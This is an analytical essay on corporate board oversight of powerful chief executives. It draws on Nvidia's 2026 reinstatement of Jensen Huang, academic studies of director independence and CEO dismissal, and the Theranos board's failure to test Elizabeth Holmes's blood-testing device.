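By 12 November Nvidia's shares had fallen as much as 19% since the previous Friday, wiping out more than $855 billion in market value, The Vanguard USA reports. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO following unanimous vote by company board* puts the fall over Huang's eleven-day absence at 24%. On 23 November the shares closed 31.5% higher, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia board’s Jensen Huang reversal raises doubts about independence, critics say*. A share that loses 24% has to gain 31.6% to recover, so one day's trading reversed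 almost the entire loss, about $1 trillion by the estimate in Asianet Newsable's *Jensen Huang's Nvidia Comeback To Be Followed By Public Senate Showdown*.

Huang alone does not account for that trillion. The shares had been falling since a record high in early October, before the first reports about him, and investors were also worried about an AI bubble. During his absence the government tightened its rules on remote access to advanced chips and announced the criminal investigation of Megaspeed, and Nvidia stopped shipping one of its licensed chips to China. On the day Huang returned, President Donald Trump said the government had no evidence that he had acted unlawfully. That statement alone would have reassured shareholders who feared a prosecution or lost export licences. Still, the price chart the directors had in front of them made Huang's absence look ruinous.

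Some of Huang's allies in Silicon Valley circulated a petition to "stand with Jensen". It is unclear how many people signed, and there was no sign of a mass walkout like the one OpenAI's staff had threatened. Brad Gerstner, whose firm Altimeter Capital had invested in Nvidia, complained that political pressure was forcing the board to act before it knew the facts. The same complaint would apply to Huang's reinstatement a week later.

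Huang testified that Trump called him twice after the resignation and said in the first call that he would be delighted to see him return, according to CBS News' *5 key takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony today*. Hindustan Times' *Five Takeaways From Jensen Huang’s Marathon Interview With Lawmakers* reports that Vice President JD Vance called the board to urge reinstatement and tried to persuade its members that Huang was not a security risk. Trump said afterwards that the board had done "what we wanted them to do", according to AP's *Fury in Congress Over Huang's Reinstatement as Lawmakers Move Forward With Hearings* (2026).

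Huang denies that the president pressured the board. Trump told CNBC that the directors were easy to convince once the share price started dropping, according to WXXI News' *Lawmakers describe 'willful blindness' by Nvidia's Huang about national security* (2026). Neither man is an ideal witness, because Trump likes to take credit and Huang has every reason to deny it to him. The board acknowledged "input from senior levels of the United States government". Nobody outside the boardroom can tell whether the directors would have held out against the market alone or the White House alone.

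The administration that wanted Huang back also grants Nvidia's export licences, and two of its agencies, the Justice Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission, were investigating the company. No official is known to have threatened Nvidia, but directors would hardly have needed an explicit threat to feel pressure. Trump said he wanted Huang back because Nvidia's future depended on Huang's expertise, which was in the country's interest. He may sincerely believe this, but it is still odd for a government to lobby for the chief executive of a company that it is investigating and whose exports it polices, and critics could fairly call this a form of capture.

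### The missing successor

The board had nobody ready to replace Huang. About 60 executives reported directly to him, and he had resisted a succession plan, according to Outlook India's *Nvidia Succession*, which draws on *The New York Times* and Bloomberg. McLaughlin and Gardizy had counted roughly 40 in their April 2025 organisation chart, *Nvidia*. If both numbers are right, Nvidia was becoming more dependent on him. Bloomberg had already reported the problem in January 2026, in *Nvidia Lacks Clear Successor for Superstar CEO Who Built Company*. Tully (2026), in *Nvidia had no succession plan when Jensen Huang quit*, reports that former chief executives of large companies thought the lack of a plan "preposterous".

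Nvidia had defended the arrangement in its proxy statement, arguing that the board had "a pool of excellent candidates" for promotion because so many managers worked directly with Huang. The argument has some merit, since Ian Buck, for example, ran the data-centre and computing businesses that bring in most of the revenue. Yet only four of the eleven possible successors listed in *11 names to watch in the Jensen Huang succession search* (Scribner, 2026) worked at Nvidia. A chief executive with 60 direct reports has many specialists under him but perhaps no one who has had to coordinate the whole company.

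It is harder to say whether Huang was irreplaceable. Michael Feldman, a portfolio manager at ClearBridge Investments, told CNA that Nvidia's technical plans were largely settled for several years and that the risk was in carrying them out without Huang to coordinate. Any such problems would have taken months to appear, so the eleven days Kress ran the company were far too short a test, even though it reported its results on schedule.

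The absence of a successor gives a chief executive power whether or not he is irreplaceable, because shareholders stand to lose more if he is removed. If the directors took the $1 trillion jump at face value, a board that cared only about shareholders would have had to expect more than $1 trillion of harm from keeping Huang to justify losing him. Hardly any misconduct costs a company that much. If a prepared deputy could have taken over at a cost of, say, 2% of a $4 trillion company, the threshold would have been $80 billion. The calculation also leaves out people who own no shares. If chips reach a foreign army, most of the harm falls on those people and barely affects the share price.

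Huang had an innocent reason for not wanting a succession plan. Rene Haas, the head of the chip designer Arm and a former Nvidia executive, said Huang believed that a plan would set his executives competing with one another. Marketplace's *Nvidia did not have a succession plan. Why?* (2026) points out that chief executives often resist such plans and that boards can become deferential to founders, but it is the directors' job to insist. When Huang came back, he told staff that Nvidia needed no succession planning, according to a CNBC report cited in inSüdthüringen's *Nvidia-Kontroverse*. None of the measures that the board announced with his return addressed succession.

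### Vouching for his candour

In a short statement explaining its decision, the board said that after a series of meetings with Huang it was "satisfied with respect to Mr. Huang's candor and ability to lead NVIDIA". It was also confident, based on what officials had told it, that he posed no national security risk. Jones added that Huang's return was in the best interests of stockholders, employees, partners and customers.

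The company said in the same announcement that the committee investigating the intelligence reports would complete its work. Kakabadse told The Straits Times that the board had "reached its verdict before the evidence is in". The board had particular reason to be careful about Huang's candour, because he had reportedly denied the relationship for about a year. He later told senators that he had not volunteered his affairs to the board, according to The Straits Times' *Takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang’s grilling by US senators*.

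Reinstating Huang makes the inquiry harder, even if the directors were reasonable to believe that a man who once hid something embarrassing was now telling the truth. Only independent directors sit on the investigating committee, and all of them had just joined the unanimous vote for him. If they now find that he misled the company, they will have to admit that they vouched for him too soon. Witnesses inside Nvidia will also be giving evidence about a man who is their boss again. In 2025 Market Basket's directors kept their chief executive suspended until the lawyers had finished. Nvidia could likewise have left Kress in charge until its inquiry ended, though its share price might have fallen further.

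The board's reliance on officials is easier to defend on national security, because the government can read intelligence files that directors cannot. But Kakabadse also objected that the board had handed its judgement to the state, making the company politically dependent, and that a later administration could withdraw the endorsement.

Other critics were harsher. John Coffee of Columbia Law School said the board appeared to be run from the White House, and his colleague Jeffrey Gordon called for the directors to resign, according to Bloomberg interviews summarised by Business Today. Mark Levine, the New York City comptroller, helps manage pension funds that hold some five million Nvidia shares. He said the directors had "proven they're not independent". Lucian Bebchuk of Harvard Law School blamed both the share price and Trump's support for Huang. He saw no indication that the board had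 secured the backing of Nvidia's largest shareholders. Two of them, BlackRock and Vanguard, did not comment.

Levine's conclusion goes a little too far. A fully independent board, with no old friends of Huang on it, might also have given way to a president and a trillion-dollar fall. The buyers on 23 November welcomed the result, and directors owe duties to shareholders. But some investors who liked the result also saw a danger. Jan van Eck, whose investment company is a large holder, said the return probably removed uncertainty but amounted to a bet that no more bad headlines would follow.

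### New controls and the December hearings

The board did change its own structure on 17 November by creating a National Security and Export Control Committee, made up only of independent directors, to oversee trade compliance. ANI reports that the committee is hiring lawyers with national security experience, who will bring in specialist advisers. This should help, because the board had no such expertise.

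Nvidia is also looking for a chief compliance officer, who will report to the board's Nominating and Corporate Governance Committee, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO After Board Vote* (2026). This would give directors a source of information independent of Huang. The officer's usefulness will depend largely on whether Huang can influence the officer's pay or dismissal, and on whether the officer can inspect customers' data centres and sales records without asking management. However, Huang told senators that he had meanwhile arranged for the chief security officer to report directly to him, according to HeadTopics' *NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang Faces Senate Scrutiny Amid Security and Personal Controversies* (2026).

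In the first week of December, Congress questioned Huang in a closed interview that lasted nearly twelve hours. He could not recall how many chips Nvidia had sold to Megaspeed, how much it had earned from them or why the sales had stopped, according to a committee summary reported in Ozimek's *Key takeaways from Huang’s congressional testimony* (2026). He maintained that Nvidia had obeyed the export laws and had never sold restricted chips to a customer it believed was diverting them. Teter testified the next day, and lawmakers said that he had contradicted Huang. KIOS's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang testifies to Senate committee* (2026) reports that Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, said Nvidia probably had the controls of a company that made video game chips. These are politicians' accounts of private sessions, and Mast was plainly angry.

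The public Senate hearing on 3 December produced firmer evidence. Huang now accepted that smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia chips into China. He also said that Teter had told him in 2025 that Megaspeed was on a list of companies to which Nvidia would not sell. Nvidia employees had visited one of Megaspeed's data centres, where some staff had not wanted them to examine the systems. So at least one control had worked, because people with direct access to the site had noticed a problem and Nvidia had cut off a major customer. By Huang's own dates, his relationship with the Megaspeed executive was ongoing then.

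It is not known whether anyone told the board about the ban in 2025. If the directors knew, they had reason to ask about Megaspeed well before Huang's relationship was first reported in October 2026. Senators from both parties were dissatisfied with Huang's answers, and the committee's chairman, Tim Scott, signalled that it would subpoena Nvidia's directors. Another Republican, Pete Ricketts, said lawmakers needed "to find out what they were aware of".

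## What studies of many companies show about independent directors

OpenAI's board gave way within five days, but a single case is a poor guide to how directors usually behave. Economists have compared thousands of chief executives and their boards, mostly at large American companies. Few of these companies hold a critical asset, and most of the studies judge executives by profits or share prices, so the results don't apply directly to a custodian.

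### Inside the boardroom

Board meetings are private, so researchers usually infer what directors do from public events such as dismissals. *What do boards really do?* (Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach, 2013) draws on better evidence, the complete minutes of eleven companies in which the Israeli government owned a large stake. The minutes cover 155 board meetings and 247 committee meetings, from one year per company between 2007 and 2009. Schwartz-Ziv read them all and coded 2,459 decisions and updates by subject, vote and whether the directors had asked for more information.

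In 99% of cases, management gave the directors only one option. The boards disagreed with the chief executive 2.5% of the time, and on business matters only 1% of the time. About two-thirds of the items before the boards concerned supervision, such as checking accounts and contracts, and 1% concerned strategy. When one company had to replace a major partner, the chief executive chose the replacement himself and told the board afterwards. The directors' only formal decision was to approve the legal papers two meetings later.

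These directors did, however, ask for further information on 8% of the issues and take the initiative on another 8%. In 63% of meetings they did at least one of these things or declined to vote with the chief executive.

Votes are also a crude measure of influence. Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach describe two boards that wanted large cuts in the annual budget. One made its chief executive draw up a smaller budget. The other approved the original figures after its chief executive replied that he regarded the interference as close to a vote of no confidence. The second case counts as agreement in a tally of votes, and a proposal that a chief executive dropped because he expected the board to reject it does not appear at all. A low rate of disagreement could therefore mean either that the chief executive fears the board or that the board submits to him.

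Eleven companies are a small sample, and these are unusual because government ministers appoint their directors, who earn between $185 and $350 per meeting. The minutes also leave out private conversations. But Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach point out that interviews with directors of listed American companies produced similar findings.

### How costly a dismissal looks to directors

Chief executives often leave, but companies seldom say that they fired them. Kaplan and Minton (2006), in *How Has CEO Turnover Changed?*, found that 14.9% of chief executives at large American companies left each year between 1992 and 2005, counting takeovers and bankruptcies. Taylor (2010), in *Why Are CEOs Rarely Fired?*, used newspaper reports to decide which departures from 1970 to 2006 were forced, and found that companies fired about 2% of their chief executives a year.

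To judge whether 2% is low, Taylor modeled a board's decision to dismiss its chief executive. In the model, the board does not know at first how able the chief executive is. Each year it revises its estimate, using profits and other signs such as market share, and it dismisses him if the expected gain from a replacement exceeds the cost of the change. Taylor then calculated which cost would produce the dismissal rate he had observed. He found that the average board behaved as if replacing the chief executive would cost shareholders at least $200 million.

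Taylor attributes most of that cost to entrenchment, meaning burdens that fall on directors but not shareholders, such as the stress of a dismissal or the loss of a friend. In an interview with Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's online magazine, he gave larger figures: boards acted as if a dismissal cost about $1.3 billion, of which only $300 million was a real cost to the company. His model predicts that without entrenchment, companies would fire 13% of their chief executives each year and shareholder value would rise by 3%.

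The gain is small partly because a bad chief executive does some damage before even a strict board can recognize that he is bad at the job. Taylor adds that shareholders may rationally accept some entrenchment at the start, because a friendly board helps attract talented candidates. He found almost no entrenchment among the larger half of S&P 500 companies, so these companies may dismiss about as many chief executives as their shareholders would want. The reason may be that their directors are more exposed to public criticism.

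Taylor's estimate depends on counting dismissals correctly, and Fortune's *Should more CEOs be fired* (2011) reports that he thought his definition probably missed some. The Israeli minutes support him. Four of the eleven companies replaced their chief executive or were doing so, and in at least two cases the board had forced him out without any public sign of it. At one company, the operating figures were so poor that the chief executive stopped reporting them to the board. After many months, some directors told him he was no longer the right person. He found a good job elsewhere, and the company publicly thanked him. If hidden dismissals are common, boards are less reluctant to dismiss chief executives than Taylor estimated.

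Jenter and Lewellen (2021), in *Performance-induced CEO turnover*, avoid the problem by not asking who was pushed. They examined 2,727 departures at American companies between 1993 and 2011, and asked how many would not have happened if the company had done well. One of their methods assumes that departures from the best-performing tenth of companies have nothing to do with poor results. With *P(x)* for the probability that a chief executive leaves in a year with performance *x*, and *P₀* for the rate in the top tenth, the probability of a departure caused by performance is:

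*(P(x) − P₀) / (1 − P₀)*

Each year, 18.7% of executives left companies in the worst-performing tenth, compared with 7.7% in the best-performing tenth. This implies that poor performance caused about 12% of those at the worst performers who would otherwise have stayed to leave. Across all companies, this method attributes 38% of departures to performance. A second method, which allows for a few performance-related departures even among the best performers, gives 55%. Earlier studies had typically classified between 13% and 21% of departures as forced.

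The new measure includes chief executives who left voluntarily, so it shows whether poor results lead to departures, not whether directors forced them. Jenter and Lewellen also find that boards learn slowly. They respond to the last three or four years of results and largely ignore older ones. After ten years with the same chief executive, they still react to new results about as strongly as at the start. This may be because boards never quite work out how good a chief executive is, or because the executive's ability or fit with the company keeps changing.

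Smaller falls in performance were enough to end a chief executive's tenure around the time of corporate misconduct or an activist campaign. This is encouraging for custodians, since misconduct may matter more there than a bad year, but the research could cover only misconduct that had come to light.

Counting departures cannot measure deterrence. If every chief executive believed that his board would discover a serious lie and fire him for it, few would lie and the board would rarely have to fire anyone. A board that never checked anything would also rarely fire anyone. To distinguish the two, a researcher would have to know what the executives would have done under a weaker board.

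### Directors who arrive after the chief executive

A co-opted director is one who joined the board after the current chief executive took office. The label applies even to formally independent directors, because chief executives usually have some say in who joins. In *Co-opted Boards*, Coles, Daniel and Naveen (2014) measured the share of each board that was co-opted at companies in the S&P 1500, an index of large, medium and small listed American firms, from 1996 to 2010. On average, 69% of directors were independent, but 47% were co-opted.

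They then tested how much a poor share return over the previous year raised the probability that the chief executive would be forced out. Raising co-option by one standard deviation, from 47% of the board to 79%, weakened this link by almost two-thirds, and on a fully co-opted board the link nearly disappeared. Pay and capital spending also rose with co-option. The share of formally independent directors made little difference to these results. Only the independent directors who were on the board before the chief executive arrived seemed to monitor effectively, and most of them would have helped to hire him.

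A founder's board may have no directors who hired the chief executive. None of Nvidia's directors could have hired Huang, however long they had served, because he had run the company since it was founded.

Coles and colleagues used a rough measure of dismissal, counting a departure as forced if the chief executive was under 60. Jenter and Lewellen show that executives over 60 also leave more often when results are poor, so some of these supposed retirements were probably dismissals. Long-serving executives tend to be older and to have more co-opted boards, so the age rule may exaggerate the effect of co-option. In the same regressions, forced departures overall become more common as co-option rises, perhaps because measured co-option restarts from zero with each new chief executive and is highest just before he leaves. The study does control for length of service, and its results on pay and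 investment don't depend on the age rule. Co-option probably weakens monitoring, though perhaps by less than two-thirds.

A change in stock exchange rules helps to test whether co-option causes these effects. In 2002 the American exchanges moved to require a majority of independent directors. Companies without one had to recruit, and the new directors joined after the chief executive had taken office. Co-option therefore rose for a reason unrelated to the chief executive's performance, and Coles and colleagues still found broadly the same effects. The rule increased the number of independent directors, but chief executives could still influence who was chosen.

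Other studies suggest how executives used that leeway. *Friendly directors and the cost of regulatory compliance* (Wintoki and Xi, 2019) finds that companies replaced insiders with outside directors who had social ties to management. *Are Executive Suite Independence and Board Independence Interrelated?* (Kim and Lu, 2016) finds that after rules made boards more independent, chief executives had closer connections with the other top executives, through appointments and existing social ties, except where the chief executive gained socially connected directors instead. For a custodian's board, the chief executive's allies in senior management may be worse than allies on the board, because senior managers are often the only people who can warn directors about the chief executive.

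Formal independence rules do not cover social ties between directors and the chief executive. Hwang and Kim (2009), in *It pays to have friends*, looked for these ties at the Fortune 100, the 100 largest American companies by revenue, between 1996 and 2005. They counted a director as socially tied to the chief executive if the two had at least two of these in common: a university, military service, a home region, an academic subject, an industry, or a close link to the same third person. By the usual rules, 87% of boards had an independent majority, but only 62% did when Hwang and Kim stopped counting directors with social ties as independent. At Cardinal Health in 2000, ten of the thirteen directors were formally independent, but only five of them had no social tie to the chief executive. One of the ten came from the chief executive's home town, had attended the same university and had given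 the chief executive's son a job.

Boards that passed both tests paid their chief executives about $3.3 million a year less (average pay was $12.8 million) and tied pay and dismissal more closely to results. Two people can share a region and degree subject without being friends, so Hwang and Kim must have misclassified some directors. But such random mistakes would normally make a real effect look smaller.

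Recent work mostly extends these findings. Miah (2025) reports that companies with co-opted boards adopt more takeover defences, which removes an outside check, and pay their chief executives more. Diversity and better governance in general reduced the harm. *Two Decades of Board Co-Option Research* reviews evidence for and against co-option. *The bright side of co‐opted boards* links co-opted independent directors to more innovation, because executives who worry less about dismissal can try experiments that may fail. This is an advantage for a research laboratory, but a director who forgives a failed experiment out of loyalty may also forgive misuse of the laboratory's asset.

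### How success weakens a board

*Endogenously Chosen Boards of Directors and Their Monitoring of the CEO* (Hermalin and Weisbach, 1998) explains how a board can grow weak without anyone breaking a rule. In its model, the board sees a period's earnings and revises its estimate of the chief executive's ability. It then either replaces him or bargains with him over his pay and who will fill vacant seats. He prefers the directors who most dislike monitoring. The new board decides how hard to look for further evidence about him, and dismisses him if the evidence is bad enough.

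A simple example shows why good results help a chief executive. Suppose an able chief executive is worth 140 to the company, a poor one 60 and an untested replacement 100. After a mediocre year, the board thinks its chief executive is equally likely to be able or poor, so his expected value is 100. A thorough inquiry would let the board keep him if he is able and replace him if he isn't. That would raise the expected value to 120, the average of 140 and 100, so the inquiry is worth 20.

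After an excellent year, the board thinks there is an 80% chance that the chief executive is able. He is now worth 124 on average. An inquiry would raise this by only 8, to 132, while losing him to another company would cost 24. He can therefore offer to stay if friendly directors get the vacant seats. The board does better to agree, and he avoids an inquiry that had a one-in-five chance of ending his job.

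After bad results, the board has more bargaining power and can insist on stricter directors. In practice, though, directors friendly to the executive may keep their seats for years and still be on the board when it has to judge whether he has misused his position.

The model fits the growth of co-option over a chief executive's tenure. Researchers had also cited falling dismissal rates as support for it, from 4.6% in the second year to 1.0% after seventeen years or more. Jenter and Lewellen dispute this reading because most methods count departures near retirement age as voluntary. Departures caused by poor performance fall much less, from 7.0% to 5.3%, so poor results still threaten long-serving executives' jobs, even though their boards may become friendlier.

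Under the same model, simple comparisons between boards are misleading. If successful executives get weak boards, many weak boards will have a chief executive who deserves to stay. Those boards will dismiss few chief executives, even if they would readily dismiss a bad one, and their companies' good results may hide the harm of weak monitoring. Coles and colleagues reduce this problem by comparing each company with itself over time, but this does not remove the effect of an executive's growing reputation. Their test of the 2002 rules is more convincing, although it applies to companies that had chosen not to have an independent majority until the exchanges required one.

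At a custodian, a chief executive may also get credit for profits that come from the asset. A company that sells something everyone needs can report record profits under a mediocre manager. Boards seem to confuse skill with circumstances. Jenter and Fadi Kanaan studied 875 forced departures between 1993 and 2009 in *CEO Turnover and Relative Performance Evaluation* and found that boards were more likely to fire a chief executive when his whole industry did badly. A board that blames executives for a bad market may also reward them for a scarce asset. The chief executive's bargaining power would then come from something the company owns.

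### Why a strict board can learn less

Adams and Ferreira's *A Theory of Friendly Boards* (2007) starts from the fact that directors both advise and monitor the chief executive. If he tells them what he knows, they can advise him better, but they also learn enough to overrule him. An independent board is more likely to use the information against him, so he may tell it less.

In a simplified version of their argument, let *A* be the value to him of better advice, *L* his loss if the directors overrule him, and *p* the probability that an informed board does so. An uninformed board leaves the decision to him. He shares his information only if:

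*A > p·L*

Suppose a chief executive gains 10 from the board's advice and loses 40 if it overrules him. He will talk to a friendly board that overrules him one time in five, because his expected loss of 8 is less than his gain. A stricter board would overrule him half the time, making his expected loss 20, so he tells it nothing. Without information, the stricter board never overrules him. Adams and Ferreira conclude that shareholders may do better with a friendly board. The Israeli chief executive who stopped reporting bad figures behaved roughly as the model predicts.

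The result depends on the directors having no other source. Suppose instead that they learn the facts without his help with probability *q*, for example from a copy of a laboratory's query log that management cannot edit. If he stays silent, they still overrule him with probability *q·p*. Talking adds only the remaining risk. The log shows what he did but not what he plans, so the directors still need him if they are to give useful advice. He now talks if:

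*A > (1 − q)·p·L*

If they find out from the log six times in ten, talking to the strict board adds 8 to his expected loss instead of 20. This is less than the advice is worth, so he talks.

A log might also be detailed enough for the directors to advise the executive without his help. He then loses less by staying silent, because he gets their advice six times in ten anyway. The factor *(1 − q)* applies to both sides and cancels out, so he again says nothing to the strict board. But the board is still informed six times in ten, instead of never. In both versions, a strict board knows more with its own source of information than without one. This holds only if the executive cannot reduce *q* by editing the log or moving sensitive work to a machine that keeps no log.

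Data on real companies also show that the effect of outside directors depends on how hard it is for them to learn about the company. In *When Are Outside Directors Effective?*, Duchin, Matsusaka and Ozbas (2010) studied large American companies when new rules forced some of them to add outside directors. They counted a company as easy for outsiders to understand if many stock analysts followed it and their profit forecasts were accurate and close to one another. Adding outside directors improved performance at companies that were easy to understand and worsened it at those that were hard.

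Kim and Lu similarly found that closer ties between the chief executive and his top managers were associated with better performance, but only at companies where it was hard for outsiders to get information. A laboratory with a secret and unique AI system would be an extreme case of such a company, so simply giving it more outside directors could make it perform worse.

These studies treat how hard it is for outside directors to get information as a feature of the company, but a custodian can partly choose it. Directors with direct technical access and an engineer who answers to them would get information more easily than outsiders who depend on management's reports. The studies also measure performance by returns to the company, so if outside directors delayed a profitable product because it might help someone make a weapon, the data would show only the lost profit.

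## Theranos: a board that never tested the device

Theranos, a Californian blood-testing company, had some of the most eminent directors in American business, but they relied on its founder, Elizabeth Holmes, for nearly everything they knew about its technology. Holmes started the company in 2003, at 19, and ran it until 2018. She said it had built a small machine that could run hundreds of tests on a few drops of blood, and investors came to value Theranos at about $9 billion. If the machine had worked, it would have become a critical asset once pharmacies and patients depended on it. It never did what she claimed, and several directors learned from the press how little it did.

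Most of the evidence comes from Holmes's criminal trial. A jury convicted her of conspiracy and three counts of fraud against investors, and acquitted her on the charges involving patients. A federal appeals court upheld the convictions in *USA v. Holmes* (Nguyen, 2025). The U.S. Attorney's Office's *Brief for the United States as Appellee* (2023) gives more detail and cites testimony and documents throughout, but it is the prosecution's account. The Securities and Exchange Commission also sued Holmes, who settled without admitting its allegations.

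### The claims and the machines

According to the SEC's complaint (2018), Holmes told executives of the pharmacy chain Walgreens in 2010 that her machine could perform about 90% of the tests a large laboratory offers. Testing for Walgreens customers began in September 2013. A newspaper article that Holmes had reviewed and approved claimed that there were more than 1,000 tests and that they were faster, cheaper and more accurate than conventional ones.

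Theranos's menu listed over 200 tests. Its own early machine, the Edison, never ran more than 12 of them. The company ran another 50 to 60 on commercial analysers that its engineers had modified to take small samples. It did the remaining hundred or more on ordinary equipment or sent them to other laboratories. Theranos never tested a patient's blood on the newer miniLab, the machine Holmes showed investors.

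The Edison also failed many of its quality-control checks, in which a laboratory measures samples whose values it already knows. One patient received a false positive HIV result. Theranos told another patient that she was about to miscarry, although her pregnancy was healthy.

Outsiders could see little of this. Theranos was private and had published no peer-reviewed research for them to examine. John Ioannidis, a Stanford professor, complained about this in a medical journal in February 2015, according to UBC Wiki. Visitors who asked to see the machine got a staged demonstration. Employees pricked the visitors' fingers beside a Theranos device, which then ran a "null protocol" that tested nothing, while colleagues ran some of the samples on commercial machines elsewhere. Bloomberg (2017) reports that Erika Cheung, who worked in the laboratory, testified in an investor's lawsuit that staff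 constantly hid things from regulators, suppliers and visitors.

### What the directors heard

In October 2015 the board had twelve members (Fortune, 2015). They included former secretaries of state Henry Kissinger and George Shultz, a former defence secretary, an admiral, a Marine general and the former heads of a bank and an engineering company. Holmes and her deputy, Ramesh Balwani, were also members. Balwani was secretly her romantic partner for much of this time.

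Two directors had medical backgrounds. Bill Frist, a former senator, was a surgeon, and William Foege was an epidemiologist. Both professions routinely use laboratory results, but validating a new analyser is a different speciality, and neither man had made his career in it. Investors can take a famous board as a sign that somebody has checked the technology, while each director assumes that another director did.

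James Mattis, the Marine general, had been more cautious before he joined. He met Holmes in 2011 and wanted the military to test her device alongside its existing equipment. He testified that this had not happened when he retired in 2013 and joined the board, O'Brien and Iyengar report in *Former Defense Secretary James Mattis invested $85,000 in Theranos*. When he asked why she wanted him, since he was "not a medical person", he was told he could help build elite teams. The seat paid $150,000 a year, MassDevice reports.

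At his first board meeting, in October 2013, Mattis saw an 89-page slide presentation. KTVU's *Former Secretary of Defense James Mattis testifies in Theranos trial* reports that Holmes claimed more than 2,000 tests and said ten of the fifteen largest drug companies had "comprehensively validated" the technology. One slide carried praise from Johns Hopkins Medicine. Mattis took these endorsements as independent support for Holmes's claims, and assumed that "Theranos results" came from a Theranos machine. On a visit that year he saw the company's analyser but none of the commercial ones.

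Mattis later discovered that other firms' machines ran many of the tests. He did not say precisely when he lost faith, but his doubts began with John Carreyrou's articles in *The Wall Street Journal* from October 2015, according to Court TV's *Former US defense secretary testifies in Holmes fraud trial*. At first he blamed "an aggressive reporter" (George Herald, 2021), and in December 2015 he was still praising the company's integrity to *The Washington Post*. He eventually stopped attending meetings and resigned a year later.

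Other directors asked even less. Gary Roughead, the admiral, knew that Theranos sometimes used other companies' analysers, but he learned how extensively from the press and still did not ask Holmes about it directly. Shultz said it had not occurred to him to probe. "Since I didn't know, I didn't have anything to look into", he testified, according to MedCity News. Yet his grandson Tyler had worked at Theranos and taken his concerns about the machine to Holmes in 2014. A Theranos spokeswoman called the published extracts from these depositions misleading.

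After Carreyrou's first article, Theranos cut its board to five members, including Holmes, Balwani and Mattis. Kokalitcheva (2015) reports in *Theranos restructures board amid questions about its technology* that the new board backed management.

### What the inspectors could do

The Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that oversees blood-testing laboratories, could inspect Theranos's laboratories without Holmes's permission. Federal law lets its inspectors enter a laboratory unannounced during working hours and examine any equipment or records relevant to its compliance with the rules. They may copy documents, interview staff, watch tests and make the laboratory run samples, and a laboratory that refuses can lose its licence.

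These powers had not been enough in 2013. According to the prosecution, Holmes misled regulators that year by having them led along a route that passed only commercial machines. By 2015, Cheung, an insider, had written to federal regulators about problems with the accuracy of the tests, and CMS described its visit that year as partly a "complaint survey" in a letter quoted by Dark Daily (2016).

Theranos had stopped using the Edison on patients by the time CMS inspected its laboratory in September 2015. Inspectors could no longer watch the device in use, but the laboratory still had records from earlier months, when nobody had been preparing for an inspection. CMS found that Theranos had kept sending out patients' results after quality-control failures. During the inspection, Holmes and Balwani texted each other that it was going badly and that they should pray.

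The 121-page CMS report found serious deficiencies in five areas, including the laboratory's director and its testing staff. The worst was in haematology, where the agency concluded that the faults put patients in "immediate jeopardy". KQED explains that CMS uses this term when serious injury or death is likely. Only 95 of more than 17,000 laboratories had a deficiency in haematology, according to Business Insider's *'A very damning letter'*.

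CMS rejected the company's proposed corrections in March 2016 and threatened to revoke the laboratory's licence and ban Holmes and Balwani from the business for two years. The same month, Theranos voided all 50,000 to 60,000 patient results the Edison had produced in 2014 and 2015. It closed its clinical laboratory later that year, and in 2017 it agreed to stay out of blood testing for two years.

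The inspectors were checking only whether a laboratory followed the rules, a narrower task than the directors had. Holmes used this to argue that poor laboratory practice was at fault and that the Edison itself was sound. Kingshuk Das, the laboratory director she had hired in December 2015, disagreed. He told her that the machine was reporting prostate results for women, and he judged it unsuitable for patients. Meanwhile, Carreyrou, who also relied on insiders, had reported that Theranos ran only a small part of its menu on its own machine, which was the fact that mattered most to investors.

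A company's records can also be lost. When a grand jury later demanded the database of laboratory results, Theranos handed over a copy that investigators could not open. Four days later, the company took the original out of service, and nobody could recover the data. The trial judge blamed deliberate actions by third parties, including the company's lawyers. Directors who want to rely on a company's records would therefore be safer with their own working copy from the start.

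### Would expert directors have been enough?

Better-qualified directors would probably have helped, since experts at two drug companies learned enough about Theranos to walk away. Scientists at Pfizer asked it technical questions in 2008 and thought the answers were evasive. They found a Theranos report "not believable," and Pfizer did no meaningful business with the company after that year. Schering-Plough, the other drug company, was also dissatisfied.

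But experts without access to the device did not always reach the right answer. Johns Hopkins has many experts in laboratory medicine, and Theranos could quote its praise to the board. According to the prosecution, Johns Hopkins had relied on information from the company and had never validated the device. An expert who sees only slides can say that a claim lacks support, but needs samples or raw data to show that it is false. Holmes could always answer that the details were a trade secret.

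Expertise also does little good if a director cannot make others listen. Avie Tevanian, an early director who had worked for Steve Jobs, kept raising concerns about the product. Holmes began to ignore him and then had another director ask him to resign, according to ABC News. Studies of many companies suggest that outside directors are least effective where information is hardest to get, and an executive who can remove directors for asking questions makes it even harder to get.

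The best way to test the Edison would have been to split blood samples and run one half on it and the other on a standard analyser. A single pair of results proves little, because any two measurements differ. Suppose the new machine reads 10% too high on average, and individual comparisons scatter around that figure with a standard deviation of 15%. Over *n* volunteers, the standard error of the average difference is:

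*15% / √n*

For 40 volunteers this is about 2.4%, so a 10% error would stand out. Theranos was spending up to $2 million a week in late 2013 and could easily have paid for such a test.

The directors would still have needed their own representative to carry the samples, load the machine and stay until the result came out. If Theranos's staff had handled the blood, as they did in the demonstrations, they could have run both halves of each sample on commercial analysers. The two sets of results would then have agreed almost perfectly, giving the board false evidence more convincing than any slide.

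Board members could have discovered some of the most damaging facts without scientific training. A list of the tests run on each machine would have shown that the Edison ran only a dozen. The directors could also have phoned Pfizer to ask about a report that Holmes passed off as Pfizer's. She admitted at trial that she had put drug companies' logos on this and other reports favourable to her device. Walgreens did track how often Theranos drew blood from a vein. Theranos had promised to do so for fewer than 10% of customers, but the figure never fell below 40%, and in August 2014 Walgreens cut its target for the following year from 500 stores to 200.

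An expert on the board would have seen sooner which facts to ask for. Adam Rosendorff resigned as laboratory director in November 2014 because he could not vouch for the results, and Theranos replaced him with Balwani's dermatologist. The dermatologist visited the laboratory twice and worked about ten hours in a year. A board member who had run a clinical laboratory would have been alarmed by this, but only if someone had told the board.

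### A founder with nearly all the votes

Directors who found out the truth would then have had to act against a founder who could dismiss them. Holmes received shares that carried 100 votes each, while ordinary shares carried one. A person who holds a fraction *s* of a company's shares, all of this kind, while everybody else has ordinary shares, has this fraction of the votes:

*100s / (100s + 1 − s)*

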